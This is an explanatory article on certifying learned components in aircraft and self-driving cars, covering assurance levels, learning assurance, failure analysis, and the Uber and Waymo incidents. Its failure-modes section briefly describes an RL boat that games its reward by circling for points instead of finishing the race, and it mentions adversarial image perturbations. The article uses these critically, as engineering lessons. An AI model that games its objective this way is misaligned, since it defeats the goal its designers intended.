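# Certifying machine learning components in safety-critical autonomous control

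## What does it mean to certify a learned controller, and why do software rules not fit?

Certification is a regulator's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its declared use. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) make that finding. Aircraft, cars, trains and industrial plants increasingly contain learned components, which are parts, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data or simulated experience. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and an automatic training process sets its constants, called weights. Most of the difficulty in certifying learned components arises because the certification rules for software assume that people first wrote down what a program must do and then wrote the program to do it.

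### From camera to steering

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft's nose on the runway centre line after touchdown, for instance when the pilots are incapacitated. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway. Each feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a small neural network. The filter blocks images that differ too much from the training images. From every other image, the network computes the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system uses the three pairs of numbers to plan a correction, the autopilot turns the plan into commands, and the actuators steer. Steering moves the aircraft, which changes the next photographs, so the system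 forms a closed loop.

Only the perception step contains a learned component. The network does not steer the aircraft directly, but if its output is two metres off, the conventional software downstream will steer the aircraft two metres off, even when that software is working correctly.

The network is tiny, with roughly 2,300 adjustable constants that would fit on a few printed pages. Software shrinks each photograph to a grid of 8 by 16 grey squares. The network passes these 128 values through layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons and outputs two numbers. The roughly 179,000 training images come from a flight simulator and all show one runway from one camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft.

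Landing aids that work earlier in the approach have a harder task. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, studied a network that finds the corners of the runway in an image. Other software then uses those corners to calculate the aircraft's position. From several kilometres away the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres. Some designs also use learned components for more of the landing process. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset of runway images, describes deep-learning pipelines that run from runway detection to guidance.

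### Hazards, failures and conditions of use

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and treats a system as safe when its risk is below what society tolerates in that setting. The tolerable level differs, for example, between an airliner and a military aircraft of the same type.

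Aviation engineers use narrower terms, defined for large aeroplanes in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A *failure* is an occurrence that stops a part from working as intended, whether it loses its function or performs it wrongly. A *failure condition* is the resulting situation for the aircraft and the people in or near it, given the phase of flight and the surroundings. The runway system has two top-level failure conditions, loss of steering and incorrect steering, and Paul and colleagues classed both as catastrophic. An *error* is a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, or one made by crew or maintenance staff. An error may cause a failure, but the FAA does not count it as one.

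A network's wrong answer on an ordinary image fits neither of the last two well. No part broke, and there may be no mistake an engineer could identify and correct, since nobody expects a trained network to be right every time. Paul and colleagues still count such an answer as a failure condition, which seems right because the aircraft leaves the runway whatever the cause.

The operational design domain is the set of declared conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as places, weather and speeds. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, note that aviation engineers use the term only for the learned part and call the equivalent for the whole system an "operational domain". A frozen model does not change once it is in service, while an adaptive model keeps learning. The FAA has aimed its first approvals at frozen models. Bello and colleagues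 point out that even for these, any later change to the network reopens the whole qualification process.

*Validation* checks that the requirements are the right ones, and *verification* checks that the product meets them. Machine-learning engineers use "validation" differently, which often causes confusion: their "validation set" is the images they hold back to monitor training. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

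### How severity sets the rigour

The worse a failure condition would be, the rarer it must be and the more evidence the developer must provide. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, give the example of a network that identifies which lamp someone has plugged into an aircraft's computer. If the network detects none of the ordinary cabin lamps, there is no safety effect, because the emergency lighting is enough. If it detects none of the emergency lamps, the failure is hazardous. If it mistakes another device for a lamp and the system powers that device, a fire may start, which is catastrophic.

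In aviation, each severity class has an assurance level, which sets how much rigour is required. The probabilities below are the FAA's, averaged over flight hours.

| Assurance level | Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
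| C | Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| D | Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement |

Industrial plants use safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4 under IEC 61508, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D under ISO 26262. SIL 4 and ASIL D are the strictest.

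The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate, according to the FAA. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the 10⁻⁷ allowance equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed with it have proved acceptably safe in service.

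Under a second rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. If all three of the runway system's perception units run the same network, trained on the same images, then three wrong answers in poor light may well count as one failure.

The probabilities apply only to failures whose rates engineers can estimate, such as worn parts and broken sensors. For design mistakes in complex software, the FAA accepts *development assurance*, which means planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that people have found and corrected the errors. "Level A software" is therefore software whose developers followed the strictest set of steps, not software with a measured failure rate of one in a billion hours. How much confidence the label justifies depends on how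 well those steps catch mistakes.

### What the rules require of ordinary software

Engineers start with the whole aircraft. They list its functions, ask how each could fail, and derive safety requirements. SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers this stage, including how to validate the requirements and verify the design. Engineers then assign the requirements to individual items. DO-178C governs software and DO-254 governs complex electronics. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right.

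DO-178C does not explain its reasoning, so a NASA team wrote out its implicit safety argument in a report for the FAA. Two of the standard's requirements matter most for learned components.

The first is traceability. Developers must show that every requirement is implemented in code. They must also show that all code traces back to a requirement, as Rapita Systems, a vendor of testing tools, explains.

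The second is structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests run. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level D needs tests for every requirement. At level C the tests must also run every statement, and at level B they must also make every decision go both ways. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", in which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

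The extra rigour of Level A can catch mistakes that weaker testing misses. Suppose the requirement is to raise the spoilers if the wheels are on the runway and the throttles are at idle, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". The program passes a test with both conditions true, which runs every line, and a test with both false, which reverses the decision. Level A also requires a test with the wheels on the runway and the throttles open. In that test the faulty program raises the spoilers, which reveals the mistake.

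### Weights do not trace to requirements

Paul and colleagues wrote a requirement that their network compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centre line when it receives a filtered image. As written, the requirement sets no limit on the error, which a tester would need. In an ordinary program, a reviewer could point to the lines of code that compute the angle. The network uses all of its roughly 2,300 constants together to do this, so a reviewer could not trace the requirement to any particular group of them, or learn how the network computes the angle by reading them all.

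Tracing parts of a network back to requirements is no easier. Paul and colleagues used the Overarching Properties, three general claims that the FAA and NASA are considering as another route to approval. One of them, "innocuity", states that any part of the product not called for by the requirements has no unacceptable impact. Engineers cannot always separate a network into parts, so Paul and colleagues argue from failure conditions instead, by listing every way the network could contribute to harm and covering each with a requirement on the network or on the equipment downstream. One such requirement makes the flight management system announce a failure when the three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. This substitute is sensible but weaker, because proving the list complete is hard, as Paul and colleagues concede, and the disagreement check cannot detect a failure when all three units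 are wrong in the same way.

Their lowest-level requirement obliges developers to include in the training data all *known* variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Developers must therefore justify the data rather than the program, and the requirement does not cover unknown variations.

Researchers have recovered a little of what traceability used to provide. Valentin and colleagues broke their landing network's internal signals into 512 recurring patterns and sorted these into runway structure and visual style (haze, colour, time of day). They found that the network's final step relied almost entirely on the runway-structure patterns. This is useful evidence about what a network responds to, but it does not connect a requirement to a weight, and the team considers a full account of a modern network's workings out of reach for now.

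### One test runs every neuron

The program that runs a network on an aircraft is ordinary software, mostly loops that multiply and add, and DO-178C suits it well enough. Paul and colleagues accordingly propose keeping the old standards for conventional parts and using new arguments for the network. But test coverage of the loops is almost no evidence of how the network behaves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

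Testers could use a finer measure, based on individual neurons. Many networks use neurons that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so a tester could require each neuron to be on in one test and off in another. A few photographs would probably meet that requirement, so meeting it would prove little. Requiring every combination of on and off neurons would be more demanding, but the runway network's 32 inner neurons could have up to 2³² combinations, about 4.3 billion. Even a single combination covers a range of images, and a good answer for one of them does not show that the network will answer well for the others.

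Coverage is useful in ordinary software because unwanted behaviour often sits in lines that the tests never execute. An unexecuted line points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that should not be there. In a neural network, the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted behaviour, and every test runs them, so coverage does not expose these gaps.

In 2021 the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE jointly reviewed whether the aerospace standards for software, hardware and systems were compatible with machine learning. SAE published the review on 30 April as *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. Besides traceability, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise it, the review raised gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, outputs that designers and users cannot explain, and the difficulty of joining a component with statistical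 performance to conventional equipment. It concluded that the traditional methods were not sufficient *on their own*, so the task was to add to them. The joint committee went on to draft a standard that, like EASA's guidance, extends the V-shaped development process into a W to cover data and training.

### A frozen network is deterministic

A frozen neural network has fixed weights and fixed arithmetic, so on the same hardware and software the same image will normally give the same two numbers every time. It is therefore wrong to call such a network "non-deterministic", as people often do to explain why software rules don't fit. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as "neither random nor unpredictable". The belief is understandable because training usually involves chance, adaptive models do change, and moving a network from the training computers to an aircraft's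 processor can alter its outputs slightly. Developers can deal with this last problem through careful control and testing on the target equipment.

Repeatability doesn't guarantee correctness, though. Paul and colleagues report that a version of the runway network trained only on afternoon images had an average squared error of 3.3 on new afternoon images and 68.9 at night. Anyone who reran the night test would get 68.9 again. Training on all four lighting conditions together reduced the night error to 15.7, which was still at least four times the error in any other condition.

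The first difficulty in certification is specification. Nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what a centre line looks like in every light and on every surface, and anyone who could would hardly need the network. The examples therefore have to serve as the specification. The second difficulty is generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside those examples. An 8-by-16 image with 256 shades of grey can take about 10³⁰⁸ forms, and there are some 26,000 test images. Most of those forms look nothing like a runway, but the tests still cover only a tiny fraction of the ones that do. Valentin and colleagues also note that test results alone do not readily separate a network that has learned the general principle from one that exploits a coincidence in the data. The runway network might work out its position partly from the ground beside that one simulated runway, and test images from the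 same runway would not reveal this.

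## How do learned components fail?

A neural network with a gap in its training tends to give a wrong answer whenever the same circumstances recur, in every vehicle that uses it, unlike a worn bearing, which fails unpredictably. Learned components fail in six main ways, and an accident often involves several of them.

### Six kinds of failure

A network may rely on a *misleading feature*, something that accompanied the right answer in the training images but has no necessary connection with it. In a joint study, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops AI for aircraft, described an aircraft-detection network that labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* attributes the error to training images of the Robinson R66, a helicopter whose rotor sits on a roughly cone-shaped pylon. A triangle was good evidence of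 a helicopter in those images, and a test set without cones would not have revealed the problem.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the most common form covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the right answer for each input, given by p(y|x), does not. Night images were such a shift for the runway network trained on afternoon images, and its average squared error rose about twentyfold. Causes of distribution shift include weather, a blurred camera, a module set to Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, and a training set that omits situations in which collecting data is too dangerous.

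Keeping a vehicle inside its operational design domain removes only some of these cases. For a car built for Europe, a Chinese road sign lies outside the domain, but a rare European sign lies inside it and may still appear in too few training images for the network to learn it. Hodge and colleagues add that a network can miss a sign because engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score, and those settings happened to work poorly for that sign. Detectors for unfamiliar inputs, which a later section covers, have to handle all of these cases.

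It can be hard to tell from outside whether distribution shift caused a failure. In spring 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one entered a flooded road in San Antonio. According to the recall report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026), the cars could slow down and then drive into the water. Floods are rare, so the training data may have included too few of them. But the slowing suggests that the software had detected something, in which case the fault may lie in the rule for what to do next.

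Networks can also be *sensitive to small changes* in the input. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at Google took a photograph that a network labelled a panda, with a score of 58%, and altered its pixels by amounts too small to see. The network then labelled it a gibbon, with a score of 99%. This happens partly because a neuron multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results, so an attacker who shifts every input by ε in the most damaging direction moves the sum by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. With 128 inputs (as in the runway network), weights of 0.5 and shifts of 0.01, the sum moves by 0.64. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically move it by only about 0.06. Deliberate attack is therefore the main concern, though dirt or a shadow can occasionally do similar damage.

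A classifier can make a *confident error*, which is a wrong answer with a high score. Many classifiers compute each label's score by taking the exponential of its final number and dividing by the total for all labels. If the only labels are "helicopter" and "bird", and they get 6 and 1, the helicopter's score is e⁶/(e⁶ + e¹), or 99.3%. Because the calculation only compares the available labels with one another, the score can still be 99.3% when the object is a cone and neither label is right. Any downstream software that accepts high scores will then accept the mistake.

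In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and training adjusts the controller to collect more of it. This causes problems if the reward omits something that matters. In 2016, OpenAI trained a controller on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat never finished the race but circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, yet scored about 20% more than human players. More training would only have made it better at circling. Similarly, if engineers rewarded a runway controller only for staying near the centre line, training would not discourage steering violent enough to burst a tyre.

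Finally, *the version on the vehicle may differ from the version the engineers trained*. Onboard processors are small, so engineers often store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which leaves only 256 possible values. In 2019 Markus Nagel and colleagues at Qualcomm reported that a simple conversion of this kind cut one image-recognition network's accuracy from about 72% to 0.1%. A few large weights had stretched the 256 values over so wide a range that the differences between small weights were lost. Rescaling the weights before conversion restored accuracy to about 71%. Any test would catch a drop that large, but a small one limited to, say, distant runways could go unnoticed. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of the EASA and Daedalean study, therefore treats it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees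 still hold after the move to the onboard system.

### How engineers look for hazards

In a *functional hazard assessment*, engineers list a system's functions and ask what would happen, in each phase of operation, if the system stopped performing each function or performed it wrongly. They then grade the effects by severity. The runway system's two catastrophic failure conditions, loss of steering and incorrect steering, are typical results.

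The method works quite well for learned components because it does not depend on how engineers build the function. But it assumes that they have listed the right functions and can say what counts as performing one wrongly. When the specification is a set of examples, someone still has to decide how many metres of error count as a malfunction.

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), engineers start with the individual parts and list the ways each can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak). They trace each failure's effect on the neighbouring equipment and then on the whole vehicle. They also record its cause, how anyone would notice it and, usually, how often it happens. A network's weights do not wear out, so analysts have to treat the whole network as one part whose output may be missing, false, mislabelled, misplaced or late. That list is useful, but it is hard to estimate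 how often each failure happens.

Suppose a network gets 1 image in 10,000 wrong in ordinary light and 1 in 10 wrong in low sun. If low sun makes up a thousandth of its images, its overall error rate is about 1 in 5,000. At an airport where low sun makes up a tenth of the images, the same network's error rate is about 1 in 100, which is 50 times higher. An error rate therefore applies only to a particular mix of conditions.

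Duplication also helps less with learned components. Two independent sensors that each fail in one hour out of 10,000 will both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Copies of one network gain little of that benefit because they tend to err together. Cars in a fleet that run the same software can also share a defect. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes 16 collisions between Waymo cars and chains, gates or similar barriers from late 2022 to late 2024. Waymo reported that all 1,212 recalled vehicles had the defect, since they all ran the affected software.

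Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed *systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) to catch accidents in which every part works as designed. It treats safety as a problem of control and has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what commands what, and what feedback comes back. People and managers belong in the drawing.
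3. For each command, ask whether harm could follow from withholding it, giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or stopping it too soon or too late.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, for example through a wrong picture of the world, a bad rule or missing feedback.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) suits neural networks better than failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) because it doesn't need failure rates. But it doesn't produce them either, so it cannot show that a system meets a target failure rate of one in a billion. Its results also depend on whether the analysts mapped the whole control structure. In the last step, analysts must identify the model of the world that the controller acted on. This is harder for a network, which spreads that model across its internal signals instead of keeping it in named variables as a conventional program does.

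ISO 21448 (2022), the automotive standard on "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults. The hazards in ISO 21448 come from *insufficiencies*, which are gaps in the specification or sensors and algorithms that are not good enough. These become dangerous under *triggering conditions*, such as low sun or an overturned lorry. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road.

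Under the standard, engineers specify the function, identify its hazards, and search for insufficiencies and triggers. They then improve its design or restrict its use, test it against the known triggers, look for unknown ones, and monitor it after release. The search for unknown triggers is the weak point, because engineers can't list hazardous situations that nobody has thought of. The claim that few such situations remain therefore depends on how widely the engineers looked.

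### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any pedestrian crossing. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. Radar detected the woman first, and the system's later labels for her came from lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

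| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
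| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency begins, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path; alarm sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

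The car lost a little speed before the alarm only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

In STPA terms, the loss is a death and the hazard is a car closing on a person with too little room to stop. The driving system commanded the brakes and steering, the operator supervised the driving system, and Uber supervised the operator. Volvo's own emergency braking would normally have been another controller, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The unsafe control action is the missing command to brake, and the rest of the analysis is about why no controller, human or automated, gave that command in time.

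The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Engineers usually give classification to a neural network, but this failure was at least partly a gap in the specification. The NTSB traces it to the system's design, which made no allowance for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

The software around the classifier made the unstable labels far more dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. A single position gives no direction of travel, so the software repeatedly treated the pedestrian as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a lane travel along it, but she was walking across. Had it kept using her earlier positions, the label would have mattered much less, because any object moving steadily across one lane will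 soon be in the next.

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, but its emergency rule then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the rule allowed hard braking only if it could avoid the collision within set limits, including a maximum deceleration of 7 m/s². Otherwise, the car would sound an alarm and slow gradually. Like the boat's reward, this hand-written rule left out something that mattered, since it gave no value to hitting a person at a lower speed.

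The report's figures allow a rough estimate of the rule's effect. The car was travelling at 43 mph, about 22 metres from the point of impact. It needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², but only about 21 metres at 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²), which police judged it could achieve on that road. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so immediate full braking might not have stopped the car in time, but it would have made the impact much slower.

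Two other safeguards were missing, Volvo's own emergency braking and an attentive operator. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement with its braking switched on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The real result might have been worse, because the simulation assumed ideal sensors and Volvo rated the pedestrian function only up to 43 mph, about the car's speed at the time. The operator was streaming a television show and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also faulted Uber for removing the second operator and rarely checking on the one who remained.

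The unstable labelling was a fault in the part of the system most likely to have been learned. The other faults were in the specification, the hand-written rules, the disabled braking and the supervision. A conventional FMEA could easily have missed these faults, since the car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told investigators its revised software would have identified the woman and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own claim about a crash it had already studied, but it is plausible because the radar had detected her early enough.

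### School buses, 2025 and 2026

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Unlike the car in Tempe, it responded correctly at first, by stopping. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how it then steered around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and drove away down the other side.

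In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, Waymo explained why its cars could move off when they should have kept waiting for a school bus. Its software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, which is sensible because a stopped car can also cause harm. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the school bus. The filing does not say whether the new predictor was a neural network. The old feature caused no such trouble until the predictions feeding it changed, so a review of each part alone could have passed both. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) has a better chance of catching the problem because analysts using it examine when a command to proceed would be unsafe.

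Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November and recalled the software in December, reporting 12 traffic citations and no collisions. In a letter on file with NHTSA, the Austin school district counted 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, since some cars may not have received it yet.

On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, does not determine the probable cause. As in Tempe, the design relied on a person to make up for the software's limits, and the person failed, this time by answering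 a direct question wrongly rather than by not looking.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus that morning. Waymo told CBS News (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*) that its cars handle school buses better than human drivers do, citing more than 10,000 human violations a year in Austin. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the totals don't show which is safer per encounter. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

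## What must developers show about the data and the training?

Before installing a network, developers could find some of the failures described above, such as a training set without traffic cones or a conversion to 8 bits that ruins the weights. EASA calls the planned work of finding and correcting them *learning assurance*. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that it adapts the development assurance used for ordinary software to components that learn from data. The component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust to disturbed inputs.

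EASA's non-binding concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets out development as a W-shaped process. Developers write requirements, gather data and train the model on the first downstroke, then verify the trained model on the first upstroke. On the second downstroke they convert the model for the aircraft's processor, and on the second upstroke they verify the converted version.

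### Requirements and conditions of use

Developers first write requirements for what the learned component must do, how well it must do it and how it should handle inputs from outside its operational design domain. They then list the parameters of that domain and give each a range. For a camera system, these include weather and time of day, as well as image properties such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One parameter's range may depend on another parameter. For example, a landing system's domain might include wet runways by day but not at night.

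Experts review the list for mistakes and omissions. An omission is especially harmful because the condition will probably be missing from both the training and test images, and then no later test will expose it.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a guide to the opening chapters of EASA's latest draft, explains why the list matters. Nobody can trace a network's output to a written rule, so EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Developers instead show that the output arose under conditions they said the system could handle. But Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*, points out that EASA does not prescribe a format or method for describing the domain. Two competent teams could describe the same airport quite differently, and every later claim that the data are complete depends on that description.

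### Collecting and labelling the data

Written labelling rules and reviews should catch wrong labels. Wrong labels undermine both training and testing, because engineers treat the labels as the truth in both. If every label puts the centre line half a metre too far left, the network will learn the error and still score well in testing, because the test labels contain the same error.

Developers must record where the data came from. These records should show if the camera differed from the one on the aircraft, or if all the data came from a single source, as the runway network's did. Developers must also be able to reproduce every change they made to the data. This should catch mixed-up units and the deletion of images that looked strange but showed something rare and real.

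EASA wants the data to be *complete*, so that every declared condition appears, and *representative*, so that conditions appear in the right proportions. One way to check completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the domain into boxes, and count the images in each box. Ten parameters with five intervals each make 5¹⁰ boxes, or almost 10 million, so the runway network's 179,000 training images would leave at least 98% of them empty. The boxes also cover only the parameters that engineers thought to list, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background in an image.

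Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year research project managed by EASA, looked for practical methods. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out (EASA, 2024). One of its tools compresses the data to two or three dimensions and plots them, so that engineers can see gaps and clusters. Another measures how complex each region of the data is, since a complex region probably needs more examples. The project's early finding was that developers must assess completeness case by case, with several methods and, usually, a great deal of expert judgement.

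Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If one landing in a thousand happens in low sun, a representative set of 10,000 test images contains about ten with low sun, too few to show much about performance in that condition. Developers can add more low-sun images and give each a smaller weight when they calculate the overall error. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) recommends this approach for rare cases.

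Developers divide the data into a training set to fit the weights, a validation set to compare versions and a test set to judge the result. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any data points with the other two. Ideally, it consists of real data, with synthetic data used only for situations such as flight beyond normal limits. Keeping the test set separate should reveal whether a network has memorised its training examples.

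### Training and testing the model

Before training, developers record the network's design, the learning algorithm, the starting values and the scores that will count as acceptable. Setting these scores in advance stops them from adopting whatever standard the finished network meets. They must also confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, since EASA does not yet accept adaptive models.

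After training, developers keep the curves that show how the error fell, and they analyse how much the result depends on random starting values or small changes in the data. If the result varies widely, a single good run may have been due to luck.

To verify the trained model, developers measure its error on the test set and check whether it meets each requirement. They add sensor noise to see whether the outputs change sharply. They also try fog, snow, inputs from outside the domain and images altered to mislead the network. EASA also wants performance results for every pair of domain parameters. With ten parameters and five intervals each, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 1,125 combinations of intervals, which a team can test. But these tests could still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide, such as night, rain and a worn centre line.

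When a test reveals a weakness, developers may improve the data or the training. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set, because the test results have now influenced the network, and the team may have to collect new test data.

### Converting the model and testing it again

Developers next freeze the model by turning its weights into constants and removing the parts used only in training. Before converting it to a format that the aircraft's processor can run, they state how far the converted model's outputs may differ from the original's. They may also simplify the model's arithmetic. If a simplification changes the model's behaviour, they must return to the training side of the W and verify the altered model there.

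The ordinary software standards then apply to the program that runs the network. According to EASA, graphics processors still need their own guidance because their parts can interfere with one another in very complex ways.

Developers run the same test set on the converted model and explain any difference in the results. They also repeat the noise and bad-weather tests, and check each requirement on the target processor and again with the real sensors attached. These tests should catch errors caused by rounding, outputs that arrive too late, and differences between the real camera's images and the training images. Finally, developers confirm that the test set covered the whole declared domain.

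### What 10,000 correct answers prove

A test result measures how a network performs on the test images, but a regulator also needs to know how it will perform on images the aircraft has yet to take. EASA therefore requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which are limits on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. Each bound has a small probability, δ, of not holding. The simplest bounds treat every answer as either right or wrong, so developers of the runway network would first have to decide how many metres of error make an answer wrong.

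One family of bounds goes back to work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in 1971. It starts from the error on the training data and a number, d, that measures how flexible the network is. In the version EASA prints, the gap between training error and true error is less than

√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples. A flexible network can fit accidents in the data as well as real patterns, so a larger d allows a larger gap. Suppose that d equals the number of weights, which probably flatters the network. With 2,300 weights, 179,000 images and δ = 0.05, the tiny runway network's gap could still be 25 percentage points. A network with a million weights would need about 124 billion images to bring the gap down to one point. EASA accordingly describes such bounds as "often too large" for neural networks.

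For now, EASA suggests bounds that ignore the network's complexity and use a large, separate test set. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, supplies one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]

where n is now the number of test images. Take 10,000 independent images, no errors and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, dividing it by 20,000 gives 0.00015, and the square root is about 0.012. Even a perfect score therefore guarantees only that the true error rate is at most about 1.2%. At ten frames a second, that allows roughly 440 wrong frames an hour.

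Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when no errors are observed. An exact calculation gives about 0.03%, or 11 wrong frames an hour. Neither figure reflects how the errors are spread over time, which matters in a closed loop. If 440 wrong frames were scattered over an hour, they might do no harm, because the correct frames around them would keep the aircraft straight, but 440 in a row would mean 44 seconds of wrong measurements.

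Both calculations assume that the test images are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as images in service. Video frames are far from independent, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. As a result, 10,000 frames from 20 landings may provide little more information than 20 independent images, and with n = 20, Hoeffding's bound is 27%. EASA's ban on shared data points does not solve this by itself, because neighbouring frames are different data points. Developers would need to keep whole landings, or better still whole airports, out of the training data.

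Choosing among networks by their test scores weakens the bound too. If developers test 100 finished networks and pick the best, they must replace ln(1/δ) with ln(100/δ), which raises the 1.2% to 1.9%. The bound no longer applies if the aircraft moves to an airport with much more low sun.

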